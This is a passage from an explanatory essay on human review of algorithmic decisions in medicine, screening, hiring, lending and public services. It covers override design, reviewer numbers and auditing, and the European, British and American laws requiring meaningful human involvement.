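All these arrangements depend on a cut-off, and researchers don't always derive it from expected errors. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a simulation with a cut-off chosen to exclude about half of all examinations. A cut-off can also stop working as intended when the software changes. A newer version of the MASAI software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Under the MASAI rule, the update would change which women get a second reader.

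Moving a system to a new setting can have the same effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on past images from five British screening services, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect decisions. The live data differed so much from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

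### Limits on overrides

An organisation can also limit what reviewers do with the cases they see, for example by giving each reviewer a quota of overrides. How often a sensible reviewer uses an override depends on how unevenly the gains from overriding are spread across cases.

For the caseworker with one override and two decisions left, half of all cases offered no gain, and saving the override was worth 5 on average. If the other half all offer a gain of 10, she should override the first of them she sees. If instead nine in ten of that half offer a gain of 2 and one in ten offers 82, the average gain is still 10 and saving the override is still worth 5, but she should pass up a gain of 2 on the first case. She will then override on the first case 5% of the time instead of 50%.

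Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of the gains from overriding, multiplying every gain by the same number doesn't change how often an ideal caseworker overrides, because waiting becomes more valuable too. So a manager can't conclude from a low override rate that overrides do little good.

The proof assumes that the reviewer recognises the gains correctly. If she mistakes tiredness for a good reason to depart from the prediction, she will use up her quota on the wrong cases. A patient who arrives after the quota has run out gets no benefit from what his physician knows. I doubt a hospital would accept this, and the argument for quotas is theoretical, so a soft limit that triggers a conversation seems safer than a hard one.

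Requiring a written reason is milder. It may discourage careless overrides, and it lets the organisation check which reasons are good. Suppose physicians override the model to admit 100 patients who take blood thinners, and 25 have a complication. They override it to admit another 100 who "look unwell", and 15 have a complication, as the model predicted. The hospital then knows to trust the first reason and to add blood thinner use to the model. If only overrides need a reason, however, reviewers may agree with the model to avoid writing one. Also asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements would reduce that temptation.

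Reviewers can easily get a good record by luck, which matters if an organisation wants to reserve discretion for those who have one. If 100 reviewers each made 50 overrides, and each override had an even chance of being right, about ten reviewers would still be right at least 60% of the time. With 400 overrides each, practically none would. The bail study couldn't reliably identify the best judges for much the same reason.

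The best experimental evidence is about a different limit, on the recommendations themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 online participants decide whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Using either piece of information perfectly, without the other, would make 76% of decisions correct.

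| Recommendations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's most accurate ones | 76.2% |
| Only those likely to beat the participant's own judgement | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Both restrictions | 80.1% |

The fourth design relied on participants hiring the engineers whatever it recommended. It advised rejecting applicants of one personality type, even though at least half of them were good, because most of the good ones were engineers. A company that followed this advice automatically would have lost out, but participants mostly knew when to ignore it.

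The researchers knew exactly what participants could see and how it related to the outcome, which real employers rarely know. Participants also needed to understand the algorithm. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about it wrong, and the differences within that group were mostly too noisy to be significant. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the best rule for choosing when to show a recommendation reduced errors by only one percentage point.

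Software can pick out a few facts from the file instead of making a recommendation. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. The readers were mathematical models, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

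### Who judges first

A reviewer who writes down her own judgement before seeing the prediction gives the organisation an independent opinion. Doing this didn't protect people from a failing AI in the heart-sound trial, but each participant there had to choose between her own answer and the AI's.

Screening programmes can give that choice to someone else. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior radiologists looked again, with the suspicious areas marked. This protects the first readers' independence, but it can only add recalls, because nobody looks again when the radiologists recall a woman whom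 the AI would have cleared.

An organisation can also combine the human and AI judgements by formula. Berger and colleagues consider the benefits of this well documented when the two judgements are independent, whereas results are mixed when people see the AI's output and then decide for themselves. The reviewer has to record her judgement before seeing the AI's and accept that she won't make the final decision.

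A large trial should show how much the order of review matters in breast screening. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that nearly 700,000 women would take part in the EDITH trial, which will test whether one specialist is enough for most images. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that researchers will randomly assign women to standard screening or one of two AI-assisted groups. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that the AI will grade images before specialists see them in one AI-assisted group and examine them afterwards in the other.

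Order also matters within a single person's judgement. The book *Noise* recommends splitting a decision into components and scoring each one separately before forming an overall view. Otherwise, a strong first impression can influence every later score. Suppose an interviewer scores four qualities, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the four scores has an error variance of 0.25. If her first impression gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, so averaging reduces it by 30% instead of 75%.

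The study of 847 management candidates supports part of this advice, since a simple sum of the ratings beat the psychologists' overall judgements. But each candidate's seven ratings weren't made independently, so the study doesn't show whether separate scoring makes ratings more accurate.

### How many reviewers

Averaging the judgements of n independent reviewers divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged:

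mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

The table uses a bias of 2 and noise of 4. In the last column, the reviewers' errors around their shared bias have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they discussed the case or saw the same prediction first.

| Reviewers | Error if independent | Error if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 16 | 5 | 12.5 |

Adding reviewers cannot reduce the mean squared error below 4, the square of the bias. A second reviewer removes half of the independent noise variance and a third removes only another sixth, so a hospital with little spare time should usually get second opinions on more cases before it gets a third opinion on any.

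For yes-or-no decisions, a majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But on a type of case where each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Averaging helped with real judgements in Goldberg's study, where the mean of all 29 psychologists predicted diagnoses better than the typical psychologist did. In breast screening, a second radiologist can catch what the first overlooked, but neither will report a cancer that radiologists can't recognise in the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening with two readers detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

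### Checking a review that is already running

An organisation can test its own arrangement by hiding the prediction on a random share of cases. It records the model's recommendation either way, so it can also work out how the model would have done alone. Suppose it shows the prediction on 1,000 cases and hides it on another 1,000:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reviewer without the prediction | 84% |
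| Reviewer with the prediction | 87% |
| Model alone | 89% |

The third row suggests that the reviewers make the system worse, although a gap of 2 points between separate groups of 1,000 could be due to chance. A manager who compares only the first two rows will miss this possibility and think the system is a success.

Scoring each override as right or wrong gives a more precise answer. Suppose reviewers overrode 60 of 1,000 recommendations and were right 20 times and wrong 40 times. The net loss is 20 correct decisions, or 2 percentage points of accuracy. If each override were equally likely to be right or wrong, a result this bad would occur less than 1% of the time.

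The score should weight each error by the harm it does. If all 60 overrides were admissions, and a missed complication does four times as much harm as a needless admission, the 20 correct overrides prevented 80 units of harm and the 40 wrong ones caused 40. The reviewers therefore reduced harm overall, even though they made the system less accurate. Both checks need outcomes that the decision doesn't hide or change, so a court would have to use the methods from the bail studies.

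Sending the same live cases to two reviewers is a small noise audit that works even without outcomes. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first decided. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and the two disagree on 12 of 100 cases, at least 12 of their 200 answers must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 6%. It could be much higher, since they may also agree on wrong answers.

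An organisation can test whether reviewers notice faulty recommendations by inserting some. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could use closed cases with known outcomes, or step in before a false recommendation affects a patient. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 inserted errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The inserted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual. The hospital also has to count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

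## What the law asks of human review and what review delivers

The main laws on human review require a reviewer with the power and knowledge to change a decision. None sets a standard for how often the reviewer should be right, so an organisation can comply even if its trained reviewer's overrides make decisions worse.

Human review has two functions in data protection law, according to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to automated decisions in the UK. It helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is therefore subject to special rules, and it is one of the things an organisation must do to comply.

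### The European rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

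The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score but not the weights behind it, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could have been left without a full explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide one and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

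The Court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a low score almost always led to refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but it does prevent an organisation from escaping Article 22 just by buying its scores from another company and making the final choice itself.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the same article. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. It says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver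 treatment, account suspensions*). The authority found that the original decisions were fully automated, so the case doesn't settle how much a person has to do.

### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the software. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring. Developers must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate:

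- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a postponement in July 2026, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

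Article 14 mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, meaning that someone must be able to override the system but needn't approve every result. It requires what they call a gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

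The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it looks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty falls mainly on developers, neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and will be hard to enforce. A developer might claim to have met the duty by putting a warning in the manual. The heart-sound trial suggests that a warning wouldn't be enough, because most participants didn't realise the AI was failing.

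### Britain and the American states

Britain used to generally prohibit solely automated decisions, but now generally permits them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may take most such decisions if they tell the person about them, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention when she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

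The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying which cases qualify. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if a human has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them, which could be true even if the reviewer never opens a file.

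The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. It is also preparing a statutory code. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The code was still forthcoming in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

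The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so most of the duties come from states. In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. Since 2025 it has also required health insurers to have a physician or other licensed professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Under separate Californian privacy rules that businesses must follow from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she can interpret the software's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have concentrated on government agencies, using a mix of inventories, impact assessments and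 human review.

### What makes a review meaningful

The ICO has published the most detailed account of meaningful review. Under its *Meaningful human involvement*, the reviewer must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the draft guidance also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant data for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to earlier ICO advice quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

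When the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers told it that their scoring tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In the ICO's example, software labels applicants green, amber or red, and a manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked the button, so different legal rules can apply to two people who apply for the same job.

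Some elements of meaningful review are easier to measure than others:

| Element | What an organisation can measure | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the reviewer can change the result, and how often managers reverse or punish overrides | Informal pressure to agree |
| Competence | The share of planted errors she catches | Extra alertness during a test |
| Information | Which records she opens, and whether her decisions predict outcomes beyond the model | Facts she sees but ignores |
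| Time | Minutes per case | Whether she spends them thinking |

The time spent on a review is the easiest measure to record, yet Article 22, Article 14 and the British Act set no minimum. These records can reveal decisions made too quickly for anyone to have reviewed them, although a long review may still be careless.

### Seconds per claim and overrides per hundred

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, an American health insurer, that flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to consider a patient's records, even if, as Cigna said in reply, the software did simple code matching, sped up payment and was used only after patients had received treatment.

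Override rates are available for three European public systems:

- **RisCanvi** estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases.
- **Poland's unemployment profiling** sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of the results.
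- **VioGén** estimates the risk of further violence against women who report a partner or former partner to the Spanish police. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its rating in about 95% of cases.

In Poland, clerks' reported reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

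These numbers look like evidence of rubber-stamping, but an override rate depends on the tool's mistakes as well as the reviewer's effort. Take two offices that each handle 10,000 cases and override 1% of them:

| | Accurate tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 90 | 20 |
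| Errors after review | 20 | 2,060 |

Reviewers in the first office catch 90% of the tool's errors, while those in the second catch 1%, the same share they would catch by picking cases at random.

An override rate is more informative alongside the tool's error rate. The Polish clerks overrode 0.58% of profiles, so if 5% of the profiles had been wrong, the clerks would have left at least 88% of the mistakes in place.

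Staff can also influence a result before the software produces it. Police officers fill in VioGén's questionnaire, prison staff assess many of RisCanvi's risk factors, and Polish clerks entered jobseekers' answers. An official who thinks a case is more serious than it looks can record an ambiguous answer accordingly. Her judgement, including any noise in it, then affects the rating, but nobody counts it as an override.

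A high override rate isn't a good sign by itself either, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed. More sensibly, the ICO advised organisations in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software *and* can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Records of what reviewers read and why they agreed can help determine whether their agreement reflects a good tool or inattentive review.

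### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the 2019 study of bail data, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, since they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising tools that agencies shouldn't use. An official can answer worries about an inaccurate or unfair tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

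The same arrangement shifts blame. After a harmful decision, the agency and the developer can say that the reviewer should have caught it, even if she had two minutes and no way to check the score. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blame can also shift from the person to the tool, as may have happened in Kentucky, where a recommendation seems to have protected judges who released defendants. In both cases, the person who appears responsible may have little reason or ability to improve the decision.

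Green proposes that agencies should have to prove, rather than assume, that human oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight is effective. The public could then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

An experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his first argument. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or one that discriminated by gender. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had some influence.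 In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Reviewers asked to prevent discrimination can see too few cases to detect it, which helps explain this failure. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of qualified men and only 30% of equally qualified women. A manager who reviews ten of these women will see about three recommended instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An analyst who compares 1,000 of the men with 1,000 of the women will see about 400 recommendations against 300, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

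The best reply to Green is that human review sometimes works. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County partly compensated for faulty scores, and teams in Colorado made better choices with a score than without one. These results are evidence against a sweeping claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they hardly weaken Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to produce evidence like Colorado's randomised trial.

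The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different response in their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that lawmakers should specify why a person is involved, which may be to correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, protect people's dignity or take responsibility. A physician who explains a decision kindly might fail a test of error detection and still be doing the job the law gave her. This complicates Green's proposal, since an agency can't prove that oversight works until somebody has decided what it is for. It also makes his complaint more pressing, because many of the laws don't specify a purpose.

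One reply, which also applies to Wang and colleagues' burden of proof, is that if a tool is rejected, unaided officials will make the decisions, and they haven't passed any test either. A sensible compromise would be to run a limited trial of the tool alongside the old process and compare the two.

Approval before launch also can't guarantee that oversight will keep working. Spatola reports from his own research that tools which simply gave people answers were associated with growing reliance, and that users then had trouble detecting even obvious errors in the advice. He recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

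### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An applicant might object to a loan refusal that no person has considered, even if the model predicts repayment better than any loan officer working alone or with the model. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the European rule to human dignity, on the ground that the rule protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. This protection covers several interests, which don't all need the same kind of review.

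One benefit of human review is that it gives applicants a chance to be heard. An applicant may want to explain that she missed payments because she was in hospital, and to have somebody consider whether that matters. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair and gave them a voice. An institution could exploit this by listening politely and never changing anything. The applicant has been heard in a useful sense only if what she says could affect the result.

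An applicant may also want reasons. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily provide a better explanation. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision, whereas a simple points score shows exactly how many points the applicant lost for missed payments. But the score can't be used to assess an applicant's argument that those payments shouldn't count.

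Finally, a person or office should be answerable for the decision. Whoever it is must have power over the process and face consequences if it goes wrong. A junior reviewer who can't change the model, the threshold or her workload is a poor candidate, even if her name is on the decision letter.

These arguments support review that the affected person can take part in. They give much less support to review by someone who silently reads a file and agrees with the score. When a Cigna doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a patient's claim, the patient wasn't heard, got no reasons from the doctor and would have struggled to hold him to account.

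### The injustice of different answers

Review can also be unfair to the people it is supposed to respect. Imagine that software provisionally refuses two loan applicants with identical circumstances. One application goes to a generous reviewer who reverses 30% of refusals, and the other to a strict one who reverses 10%. If neither reviewer's choices have anything to do with the applicants' circumstances, the two people will get different answers with probability

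0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

If a lender approves one of two equally deserving applicants and refuses the other, the refused applicant has a legitimate complaint, even if the lender's average decision is no worse than before. Giving both applicants an individual hearing doesn't remove that complaint. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists more consistent decisions and less human variability among the benefits of automation.

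But treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike. The man on a blood thinner has a bleeding score of 1, the same as another man who takes no medicines. Sending both home is consistent with the recorded data but ignores a difference that matters. The argument from equality is therefore strongest against overrides made for no consistent reason, and weak against a physician who asks every patient about blood thinners and admits those who take them.

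An institution can largely reconcile individual judgement with consistent treatment by turning a good reason for one override into a rule for later cases. If a hospital stay excuses one applicant's missed payments, the lender should ask other applicants about hospital stays. Some individual judgement will remain, since no list of reasons is complete. But a reviewer who can't say what would justify the same exception for someone else is probably not responding to a relevant difference.

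### Review before the decision or appeal after it

An appeal can serve these aims better than an advance check because it is started by the affected person, who knows which facts the software got wrong or left out. Reviewers can also give each appeal real attention because people contest only some decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, required an opportunity to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

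Many people don't appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to contest denials made with its system. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and an organisation has 1,000 minutes for review. It could review each refusal for one minute before issuing it and perhaps catch 20 errors, or it could spend 20 minutes on each of 50 appeals. If those 50 people are a random 5% of everyone refused, only about five of them will have been wrongly refused. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, appeals would correct more errors than the earlier review only if more than 20 of the 50 appellants had been wrongly refused.

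People with good cases may well be more likely to appeal, but those who need help most can be the least able to ask for it. Clear reasons for the decision, a simple form and free advice would all help them. Continuing a benefit payment until the appeal ends would also help, because winning three months later is little use to someone who couldn't pay her rent in the meantime.

Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. A patient may challenge a refusal of treatment, but one wrongly scored as safe has no reason to question his discharge until he starts bleeding. A defendant won't appeal his own release, and a child whose family nobody investigates usually can't appeal at all. In these cases, and wherever a mistake can't be reversed, a check has to come before the decision takes effect.

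European and British law tend to treat human review before a decision and human review after it as substitutes. If a person is meaningfully involved beforehand, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the special rights to human intervention and to contest the decision don't apply. The ICO tells employers to provide meaningful involvement for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions. A rejected applicant may therefore have a stronger right to be heard if software rejected her than if a recruiter did after ten minutes with her file, although other laws, such as discrimination law, may still protect her. This makes sense only if the recruiter's review gave her what an appeal would have, which it usually didn't because she wasn't present.

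An organisation can tell people what it proposes to do and why, and invite a reply before the decision takes effect. A driver with persistently low ratings could then explain that most of the complaints came from one week when his car was faulty. Immediate suspension is easier to justify for suspected fraud, because waiting could let the fraud continue. But a suspended driver loses income from the first day, so the company should give him a prompt hearing with someone who hadn't already approved the suspension.
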